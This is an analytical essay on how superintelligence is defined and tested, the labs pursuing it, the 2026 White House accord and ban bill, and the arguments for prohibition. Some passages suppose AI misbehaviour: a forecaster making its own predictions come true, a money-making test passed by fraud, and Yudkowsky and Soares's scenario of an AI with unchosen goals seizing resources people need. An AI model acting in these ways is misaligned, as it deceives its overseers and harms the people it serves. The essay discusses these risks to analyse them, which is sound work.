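The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in the 1960s. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes him describing a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most people now use Nick Bostrom's definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires a mind to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's definition is slightly more lenient, because a system can qualify without greatly exceeding humans in every domain.

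Neither definition gives a number for "far" or "greatly". The philosopher David Chalmers came closer with a definition that appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). It requires a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This conveys a very large gap, but no scale gives meaningful scores to both a mouse and a physicist.

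"Domains of interest" also doesn't specify whose interest counts. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that intelligence, like health, is partly a value judgment, so every definition of machine intelligence contains a choice about which abilities matter. One test they discuss, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. If a system outdid every physicist but failed this test, someone who counts only mental work would call it superintelligent, but someone who also counts physical work might not. Kennedy's goal also rested on a value judgment, but he stated it so precisely that even people who thought it a waste of money could agree on whether NASA had achieved it.

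Bostrom's definition is partly testable. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, described a test for AGI to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Testers try the machine on a wide range of cognitive tasks and then search for any task on which people still do better. If they can't find one despite real effort, the machine is an AGI for practical purposes. A similar search with leading experts could refute a claim of superintelligence by finding a few important fields in which the experts still do better. But a search that found nothing would show only that the experts aren't ahead, not that the machine greatly exceeds them.

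### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to replace such judgments with mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. Each one responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.
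- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose that there are only two environments, a simple game with K = 3 and a more complex one with K = 5.

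| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complex game | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Intelligence, Υ | | 0.119 | 0.094 |

Agent A scores higher, although B plays the complex game perfectly. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure K. If another language described the complex game in three bits and the simple one in five, A would score 0.053 and B would score 0.141. The lengths of a game's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking in this example.

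Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. A doctor with incomplete records, for example, has no guarantee that the simplest rule fitting them is right for the next patient. The formula does need unequal weights, because an infinite number of equal ones would not add up to a finite score, and Occam's razor is one way to choose them.

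Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that an estimate can keep getting closer to the true score, but the tester never knows how close it is. A practical version could run an agent in many randomly generated short programs and average its rewards, but most of these programs would have little to do with medicine or law.

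*Universal Intelligence* says that a good definition should be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. Its formula is formal, but it isn't a practical test, and it's objective only once everyone agrees on a language for measuring K.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the formula to show that intelligence can lie on a continuum that extends beyond humans. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, achieves the highest possible score. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum dismissed arguments about whether machines could surpass people in general intelligence, partly because nobody could compute an upper limit for machines. AIXI defines that limit mathematically, but nobody can compute it either. The formula also doesn't specify where on the scale superintelligence begins, and nobody knows a human's score.

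### Better than an entire research field

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so at least ten times faster. It must do this in virtually all areas of human activity, which excludes specialist programs such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

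The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and so match any machine.

Tim Genewein (2026) restated the idea for a wider audience in *What comes after AGI?*, a November essay for the DeepMind Institute. The essay describes intelligence as a continuum and discusses several routes from AGI to superintelligence. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* summarises the essay's standard for superintelligence as consistently outperforming teams of specialists in almost every field of human interest, including research that now takes years.

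This is the most concrete definition, but testing it directly would be extremely expensive. Paying a control group of 20,000 experts $100,000 each per year would cost $20 billion over the decade for a single problem. The experts would also have to work without using anything they had learned since 2010.

The historical record could serve as a less expensive control group. A developer could train a system only on material from before 2011, let it work on a field for a year, and compare its discoveries with those the field made from 2011 to 2020. This would work best in mathematics and theoretical physics, where progress depends less on new experiments. However, a system trained on less data might be weaker than the developer's best model, and any material from after 2010 in the training data would spoil the comparison.

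Genewein and colleagues also mention a stricter alternative, under which a system would count as superintelligent if it performed practically the same alone as with a large group of humans. They prefer their main definition because the alternative could set the bar much higher, and because it might lead people to conclude wrongly that they no longer had any part in deciding which results are useful. But the alternative is easier to test, since a laboratory can measure how much human help adds without paying 20,000 people for ten years. Some of the necessary data already exist in rough form, such as OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help.

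*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the comparison with experts into a statistical test. It groups tasks into families and calculates a margin for each:

m = (average score of the agent − average score of the expert team) / standard error of the difference

For example, an agent might win a family of tasks if m is at least 2, and count as superintelligent only if it wins every family. Suppose that a family contains 25 tasks, the agent averages 0.80 and the experts 0.74, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is then 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so m is 0.06/0.02 = 3 and the agent wins. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error would be 0.002, and a lead of only 0.004 would be enough to win. The test therefore measures the certainty of the lead rather than its size, which is what "super" refers to. Requiring a minimum lead would solve this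 particular problem.

The scale also requires self-improvement to keep accelerating. A system that cured most diseases but never improved itself would not count as superintelligent, so the definition is partly a claim about how superintelligence will arise.

### Sutskever's eager student

Sutskever thinks these definitions are aimed at the wrong thing. He told Patel that the term AGI arose in reaction to narrow programs such as chess computers, and that the success of pre-training then led people to imagine a finished mind that can already do everything. Humans aren't AGIs in that sense, he argues, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. When Patel described this as a mind that can learn to do every job,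 Sutskever agreed.

A test would measure learning instead of knowledge. Testers could put the system and human trainees into a range of jobs and record how long each takes to work at a professional standard. Invented jobs, with rules that appear nowhere in the training data, would show whether the system was learning or had already practised. Continual Learning Bench and ARC-AGI-3 do this on a small scale, but properly testing a system on surgery or running a company would take years.

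Sutskever's definition barely specifies how far the system must exceed people, who can also learn a very wide range of jobs. Patel supplied most of the missing advantage by noting that copies of the system could learn every job at the same time and combine what they learned, which human trainees can't do. On this reading, a single copy might be no better than a gifted teenager, and only the whole group would be superintelligent. Testing one copy would therefore miss most of what makes the group superintelligent.

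### Why human-made tests run out

Most of these proposals rely on people to write tasks, supply correct answers or judge results. The saturated benchmarks described earlier can't measure further progress, and scores stop being informative even before a benchmark is saturated. On a test of 100 questions, a system that gets each question wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so it may score the same as a system that makes a tenth as many errors.

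Mistakes in a test's official answers become a larger problem as systems improve. If five of 100 answers are wrong, a system that is always right scores 95, while one that repeats the examiners' mistakes scores 100. Developers who train towards the higher score would make their system worse.

Examiners can generally write only questions that somebody can answer or at least check, which limits how hard they can make a test. If judges cannot understand either of two proposed economic policies, they may pick the one that sounds better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 complaint about human intelligence tests, that intelligence is simply "what the tests test". A developer who trained a system on a fixed set of tests and then called it superintelligent would invite the same complaint.

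The problem isn't universal. Chess programs are far stronger than any person, and their developers still measure progress by having them play each other. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 800 Elo points means an expected score of 99%, and ratings have no upper limit. The ratings work because the rules of a game determine who won. If two systems competed in diplomacy or medicine, people would have to judge the result themselves or trust another machine to do it.

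### Tests that don't need an answer key

Open problems are the most obvious substitute, because nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. Genewein and colleagues list recent attempts by AI systems, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Such results are much stronger evidence of ability than another perfect exam score. But a problem may be unsolved because it is extremely hard or because few people have tried it, and often nobody knows which until someone solves it, so counting solutions doesn't produce a reliable scale. Each problem also works as a test only once.

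Proof checkers can replace human graders in part of mathematics. If a system writes a proof in Lean, a program checks every step, however long or unfamiliar the argument is. The program does not check whether the formal statement matches what people meant to prove. If somebody meant to prove a property of all prime numbers but accidentally wrote a statement about the primes between 24 and 28, Lean would accept a proof of almost any property, because there are no primes in that range. The program also can't determine whether a theorem is important. Very few questions outside mathematics and software have a complete formal statement.

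Forecasts can be checked against what later happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.21, while a good forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 340 similar, independent questions.

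A superintelligent forecaster could score only slightly better than a good human one, because chance limits both. Questions about the next 20 years would distinguish them better but would take 20 years to settle. A system with enough influence could also improve its score by making its predictions come true.

Real-world results, such as new medicines, are closest to what people want, and a fake cure is eventually exposed when patients don't recover. But results arrive slowly, and it's often hard to tell how much they owe to the system rather than to its users, its budget or luck. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a test from Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. If 1,000 copies each placed everything on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, about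 100 would pass without any skill. A machine could also pass by committing fraud, so somebody would have to check how it made the money.

A convincing case would probably combine these tests, since their weaknesses differ. A system that solved famous problems in many fields, forecast well and produced new treatments in repeated trials would satisfy many people who can't agree on a definition. But they would recognise superintelligence only after it had been built, and an engineer also needs to know whether this year's system is closer to it than last year's.

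### Is "super" only a matter of quantity?

Some critics think the word "superintelligence" is misleading. Researchers who explain why machines will be superintelligent point to faster processing, larger memories and the ability to make copies. The critics see these as better equipment for familiar thinking, not a new kind of intelligence. They also argue that an expert can explain nearly anything to a motivated learner with enough time, so there is no basis for claiming that some thoughts will always be beyond human understanding. They conclude that people should worry about ordinary faults repeated at enormous speed and scale.

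The advantages that Genewein and colleagues list largely fit this description. They include faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, exact copies that keep their memories, and direct sharing of experience, all of which grow with computing power.

But the definitions don't require a new kind of thinking, and a difference in quantity could satisfy both. Bostrom's requires much better performance, and DeepMind's requires better results than a large group of experts in less time. A person could in principle do a language model's calculations with pencil and paper, so in one sense the model does nothing a person couldn't. The difference in speed still matters, because one token from a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion operations, or roughly 4,400 years of work for a person doing one per second.

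Whether more copies and speed would be enough to build a superintelligence is a separate, factual question. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of a million copies solves it is 63%, assuming their attempts are independent. If the system can't form a concept that the solution needs, the chance is zero for any number of copies. The copies also need a way to recognise the successful attempt among a million, which is the measurement problem again.

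*Что будет после AGI* (2026), a report on the DeepMind Institute essay, says that Genewein thinks greater speed and numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but that scaling alone doesn't guarantee every necessary ability. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that more capacity could be a hindrance. People can exchange information only slowly, which forces them to form compact, abstract ideas, while a machine that exchanges vast amounts of raw data may never need to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, but it is unclear whether they could invent equally useful ones.

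The quantitative reading makes superintelligence look more like an engineering target. If a human-level system existed and quantity were enough, developers could build more computers and measure how much performance improved each time. If some problems require new concepts, developers would also have to find out how a machine can form them, and more computing power might not help with that.

### The White House accord and the ban bill

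On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is one page long. The accord calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. It doesn't appear to define "super intelligence". The long extracts in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* contain no definition, and the commitments concern "frontier" models, meaning today's most advanced ones.

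Trump also signed an executive order that day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and government agencies are supposed to say super intelligence instead, even for AI that filters spam. Trump said he chose "super" because it was the best word and the simplest. The order has no definition either, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, and it can't change the legal definition of AI that Congress passed in 2020. It gave the president's science adviser until 28 November, 60 days, to propose a definition, but no proposal seems to have appeared in the press by 4 December.

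The bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September does need a definition, since some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first criterion sets a lower threshold than Bostrom's definition but has all the same problems. The second could apply to a system that is dangerous in only one field, and nobody could safely run a full test of whether a system meets it.

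The bill's pause on other advanced AI uses a threshold that an inspector could check. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 17 times as many as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The bill lets a new government department adjust the threshold every year.

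## The plan to build superintelligence directly and the objections to it

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, which at least four organisations have named as their goal since 2024. Of these, only Safe Superintelligence Inc. set out to build it without selling anything first.

### Four programmes

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight-shot lab aims to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products first. SSI plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stays ahead.

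SSI keeps its research secret. Sutskever told Patel that it is about reliable generalisation, which he thinks is what today's models lack most. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him as saying it focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". In July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested in SSI after a rare look at this research. Nvidia's new chips are supposed to give SSI ten times its previous computing power, within 12 months according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

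Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. SSI had previously raised $3 billion, which brings the total to $8 billion, the figure Singh gives in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product was close. SSI seems not to have released one by early December.

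OpenAI has taken the opposite route. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim for superintelligence. He also defended releasing AI gradually, so that society could adapt and OpenAI could learn from experience. OpenAI works on language models, agents and the automation of its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that for $20 a month users can now access a model that surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains".

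Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and a month later Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasts this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally. So far the lab's output looks much like its competitors'. It released a model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that the model's benchmark results were excellent but that Meta had presented them in a suspicious way. Muse Charm, a small device for Meta's AI assistant, is due in December, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

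Microsoft's version is the most restrained. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman announced a team that would build very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and limit their autonomy. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI. The team's progress is hard to judge from outside. In October, Mowshowitz noted with some surprise that a new model, Microsoft-Decision-1, appeared to be based on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is unclear whether Suleyman's team was involved.

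### The case for the straight shot

Sutskever's main argument is that a company with products has to take part in what he calls the rat race, which exposes it to difficult trade-offs. He would like to insulate SSI from the competition and "come out only when we are ready".

OpenAI faced the kind of pressure he means in the last week of September 2026. On Monday it said it had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. On Tuesday it launched a mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of the price of its flagship, which Gulf News describes as an escalation of a price war with Anthropic. That day Altman explained that he had ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 because he wanted to focus on the mission without "all of the challenges of being a newly public company". Sutskever has a similar reason for avoiding the market altogether.

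The other advantage is that research can focus on a single approach. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was thought to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total at the time. Sutskever answered that large companies divide this computing power among many projects and types of data. If OpenAI split $5.5 billion evenly among ten lines of research, each would get $550 million a year. If SSI spent its original $3 billion on a single line over three years, that line would get $1 billion a year. But Patel also asked how SSI would find the right idea if it had 50 of them. Dividing $1 billion a year among 50 ideas would leave $20 million for each, and SSI would lose most of its advantage.

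Sutskever thinks early tests of an idea can be much cheaper than that. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics chips, and he says no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks the main shortage is of ideas. He says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", everyone started doing the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas.

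I find the argument about research more convincing than the one about pressure. SSI has no customers, but investors have put billions into it, and when Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would reveal itself. Competitors can also put pressure on a company that sells nothing. Meta tried to buy SSI, and when Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta. If SSI believed that another company was about to build superintelligence first, it would have much the same reason to hurry as anyone else. Still, commercial pressure does not always decide what a company does. OpenAI abandoned a release and suspended some of its training in the middle of a price war.

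### Nobody knows the mechanism

The objections to these programmes differ in what they would rule out. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or the word is too vague to guide anyone, it can't be an engineering target yet. Patel objects to the straight shot as a route, but he could accept the same goal if companies approached it through a series of products. Other critics think nobody should aim at superintelligence even if they could reach it.

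Sutskever agrees with much of the criticism about the mechanism. He told Patel that today's methods will "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody knows how to build the system he has in mind. He called SSI "squarely an 'age of research' company" and said it is investigating some promising ideas to see whether they are right. In November 2025 he forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which means 2030 to 2045. That range is reasonable for someone still looking for the central idea, but an engineer couldn't plan a project around it. SSI's website opens with the much more confident claim that superintelligence is "within reach".

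The best reply is that a distant goal can still guide research, because it affects which results are worth following up. Researchers can test a new learning method in stages, first checking whether a small network using it learns from fewer examples than a standard one, and then whether the advantage remains at ten and a hundred times the computing power. If it does, part of the remaining work becomes engineering.

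SSI may have reached the second stage. In November 2025 Sutskever said that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was correct. In the July announcement he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". So far, the only outsiders known to be convinced are investors. Nvidia is a poor judge because it sells the chips that SSI will use, and the deal moves SSI away from Google's chips, which SSI had mainly relied on. SSI could provide much better evidence by publishing a curve that compares its method with a standard transformer at several sizes, without revealing how the method works.

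### The six traps of a vague goal

A vague goal could also damage the research itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. It mentions superintelligence only in passing, as a related term that people disagree about for similar reasons, so its argument may not fully apply to the goal of building superintelligence.

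**Illusion of Consensus.** People who use the same word may wrongly assume that they share a goal, and this applies readily to "superintelligence". SSI wants an eager student that can learn any job, Microsoft wants bounded systems for particular problems, Meta wants a personal assistant, and Altman emphasises tools that speed up science. If a government asked all four how close they were to superintelligence, their answers would refer to different goals.

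**Supercharging Bad Science.** When researchers don't define a concept precisely, no result can refute their claims about it. They may also present exploratory work as if it had confirmed a hypothesis. This objection applies only partly to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' standard, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts, is fairly precise, though expensive to test. Sutskever openly describes his own work as exploratory. A different problem is that SSI keeps its work secret, so outsiders can't check its experiments for errors.

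**Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Developers may treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which is also a measure of superintelligence, so the trap clearly applies there. It applies less to Suleyman and Sutskever, who make their choices openly, though still on behalf of everyone else. Suleyman states his values in the name of his project, and Sutskever says superintelligence should care about sentient life.

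**Goal Lottery.** Researchers may adopt a goal because of money, luck or circumstances, without a good scientific or social reason. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. SSI has less reason to define its goal by sales, but it depends on investors and on chips from one of them, so it still has a reason to prefer ideas that need a lot of chips.

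Developers may build up **generality debt** by using the promise of a general system to postpone decisions about what it is for, how to test it and who will use it. The term plays on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. Aiming for superintelligence may well create more of this debt than aiming for AGI. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that "with superintelligence, we can do anything else," and anyone who believes this has little reason to decide now whether to work on malaria or batteries first.

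**Normalized Exclusion.** Communities and experts who will have to live with the technology have no part in setting its goals, partly because so few people can afford the computing power. A secret laboratory excludes more people than a company with a public product, because the company's users can complain.

Most of the argument therefore still applies, and some of it applies more strongly. The paper gives many examples of bad practice in AI research but doesn't show how much damage these traps do. It doesn't compare laboratories that pursue AGI with similar ones that don't, so some of the problems might be just as common if nobody used the term.

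The paper acknowledges that better definitions might be enough. But it argues that people mostly want AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with its recommendation of many specific goals. The terms also have cultural associations that encourage hype, however carefully researchers define them.

Sutskever could accept the recommendation and use it in his own defence. If almost everyone is scaling the same recipe, a small laboratory with a different one makes the field more diverse. One research group can pursue a vague and distant goal without much harm to the rest of the field, but the goal does harm when the largest companies, the investors and the government all adopt it.

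### Safety through use

Patel knows of no other branch of engineering in which people made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them. He doesn't see why superintelligence would be different. Widespread use also reveals faults too rare to show up in a developer's tests, such as the harmful act in one run out of 1,000 in the earlier example. Gradual access would also give people time to prepare for a technology whose uses nobody can fully foresee.

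Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only difference is "the first thing that you get out of the door". The system would learn its jobs through a period of trial and error. This fairly corrects the idea that a finished superintelligence would appear overnight, but it answers only part of the objection. A company that has released ten weaker systems will have gone through ten rounds of correction before it releases a powerful one, while SSI would begin its first round with a system that might already be very capable.

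He has moved some way towards Patel's view. Asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he said "Maybe". He said the plan might change because it could take too long, and because there is value in people seeing the best AI out in the world, since reading an essay about future AI doesn't compare with watching an AI do something. He also said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI early and in steps, and that this might affect SSI's plans. Eight months later, the announcement with Nvidia still called SSI a straight-shot lab.

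Sutskever also predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety and governments would want to act. The pauses, bills and accords of 2026 fit this prediction quite well. But the attack on Hugging Face, a major cause of them, started in an internal evaluation. A laboratory can therefore have a serious incident without releasing anything, and if it has no customers or outside evaluators, the public may never learn what led up to it.

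Learning from use works only for failures that people notice and survive. The aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one destroyed a single aircraft. If a system had a rare fault that nobody could recover from, widespread use could make disaster almost certain, and the developer might well have missed the fault in testing. Patel's argument is a good reason to release weaker systems before strong ones, but it gives much less support for releasing a system whose first serious failure could do irreversible harm.

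### Narrower goals

If people want cures, cheap energy and better software, developers could aim at those directly. A system for designing proteins has a clear measure of success, and there is no obvious reason it would learn persuasion or hacking. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also recommends specific goals, and Suleyman's essay takes a similar position. Singh describes a more technical version, the start-up Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, which is meant to limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways people can understand and control.

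Sutskever also likes part of this idea. He told Patel that a superintelligence could be both useful and narrow, and that there could be many of them. He expects competition to produce this without a rule requiring it. A company that has used a huge amount of computing power and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, will be hard to catch, so others will choose different niches. Patel objected that a system that learns like a person can learn anything, so one company could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument. If Patel is right, specialization would depend on several companies getting such a system at about the same time.

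The best reply in favour of a general goal is that narrow systems increasingly depend on general ones. Microsoft's own showpiece, the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, is a narrow product of this kind. In 2025 it solved about 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, while practising doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books, averaged about 20%. It achieved its best result by organising the work of o3, a general language model that OpenAI had already built.

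A narrow AI system can still be dangerous if, for example, it excels at breaking into computers. But a limited product restricts what its users and the system itself can easily do, and it is much easier to test than one meant to do everything. Narrow systems can provide much of the benefit sought from superintelligence. How much would still require superintelligence depends on whether separate specialized systems can solve the hardest problems, which nobody knows yet.

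### Calls for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would not cover other AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

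Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not design a modern AI piece by piece. They grow it by training, and they can't read its goals in the weights.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
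3. A superintelligence would therefore probably end up with goals that nobody chose, and almost any such goal is easier to achieve with resources that people need.
4. It would be able to take those resources, and people would get no second attempt.

They want an international treaty to supervise powerful chips and restrict research into more efficient training methods, and they accept that states may have to use force to uphold it.

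Evolution is their main example of the second step. It selected our ancestors for having children, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Patel and Sutskever found the same process more encouraging. Patel wondered whether it might be an example of alignment success, because drives that evolved long ago in a very different environment still guide people. Sutskever was struck by how reliably people care about their social standing, even those with severe mental or emotional problems. No sensor measures social standing, and he found it mysterious how evolution made people care about it. But he conceded that hunger misleads people where food is abundant. Both sides seem to be right about evolution, which instilled strong and lasting desires that are not quite the ones it was selecting for. The example doesn't show whether a similar mismatch in a superintelligence would be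 tolerable or fatal.

SSI's implicit answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that safety and capability depend on solving the same problem. Sutskever suggests that an AI's ability to learn human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile, and that both could be cases of unreliable generalisation. If his research solved that, it might also make alignment easier. The idea is serious but needs evidence, because an AI that generalises well could understand human values perfectly and still not act on them. Sutskever proposes giving AI the goal of caring for all sentient life. Patel immediately pointed out that if AIs can be sentient, as Sutskever expects, most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, and people will be a tiny minority. Sutskever admitted that it might not be the best criterion. He would also like a cap on the power of the strongest systems, or an agreement to restrain it,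 but he doesn't know how to achieve this.

The usual practical objection to a ban is that nobody could enforce it, and that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. If the word "superintelligence" is too vague to guide research, it is also too vague for criminal law, which is why proposals tend to limit chips and computing power instead. Such limits are easy to check as long as progress needs enormous data centres. If SSI found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, dangerous systems might need far less computing power, and the limits would become much harder to enforce. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to worry about SSI in particular, even though it has far less computing power than its rivals.

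The demand has continued. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed lawsuits that aim to make the AI companies stop and a protest at Anthropic on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

### Attention and power

A political objection would apply even if superintelligence were harmless or impossible. *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, argues that talk of superintelligence moves attention and power towards the people who claim to be building it. If a godlike machine seems inevitable, its builders look like the only people qualified to manage it, and problems such as surveillance and poor working conditions look minor. The argument also applies to those who warn of extinction, because they too assume the future will be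 decided at a few companies.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Singh reports, citing The Economist, that 29 new AI research laboratories raised $23 billion over two years, though fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. SSI reached a $32 billion valuation without a commercial product. President Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence" made the term an even less accurate description of what companies have built.

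But a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Investors and politicians also had reasons to exaggerate the promise of nuclear power, and the dangers of nuclear weapons were real. Attention to superintelligence doesn't always strengthen the companies either, and in 2026 it also brought them lawsuits, investigations and a bill that included prison sentences. Governments can regulate surveillance and working conditions at the same time as dangerous research, and several obvious measures, such as outside audits and a duty to report incidents, would help with both.

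The worry about power is harder to answer if the plan succeeds. Sutskever considered a future similar to the one Zuckerberg promises, in which everyone has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and occasionally sends them a short report. The person reads it and says, "Great, keep it up". Sutskever thinks this would be precarious because the person would no longer be taking part. The only lasting solution he could offer, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become partly AI through some advanced form of brain implant.

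## Reaching superintelligence by automating AI research

A company can also aim for superintelligence indirectly, by building a system that does AI research and leaving it to find whatever is still missing. Sutskever's straight shot depends on people having the right idea, whereas this plan only requires today's models to become good enough at research to help find it.

Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, so no single program has to rewrite itself.

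### Why a missing part need not mean a long wait

The component view fits a short timeline more easily if AI can help find the missing parts. Suppose researchers would need another ten years to find them at today's pace. If AI triples that pace after the first year, the remaining nine years of work take three, and researchers find the parts after four years in total.

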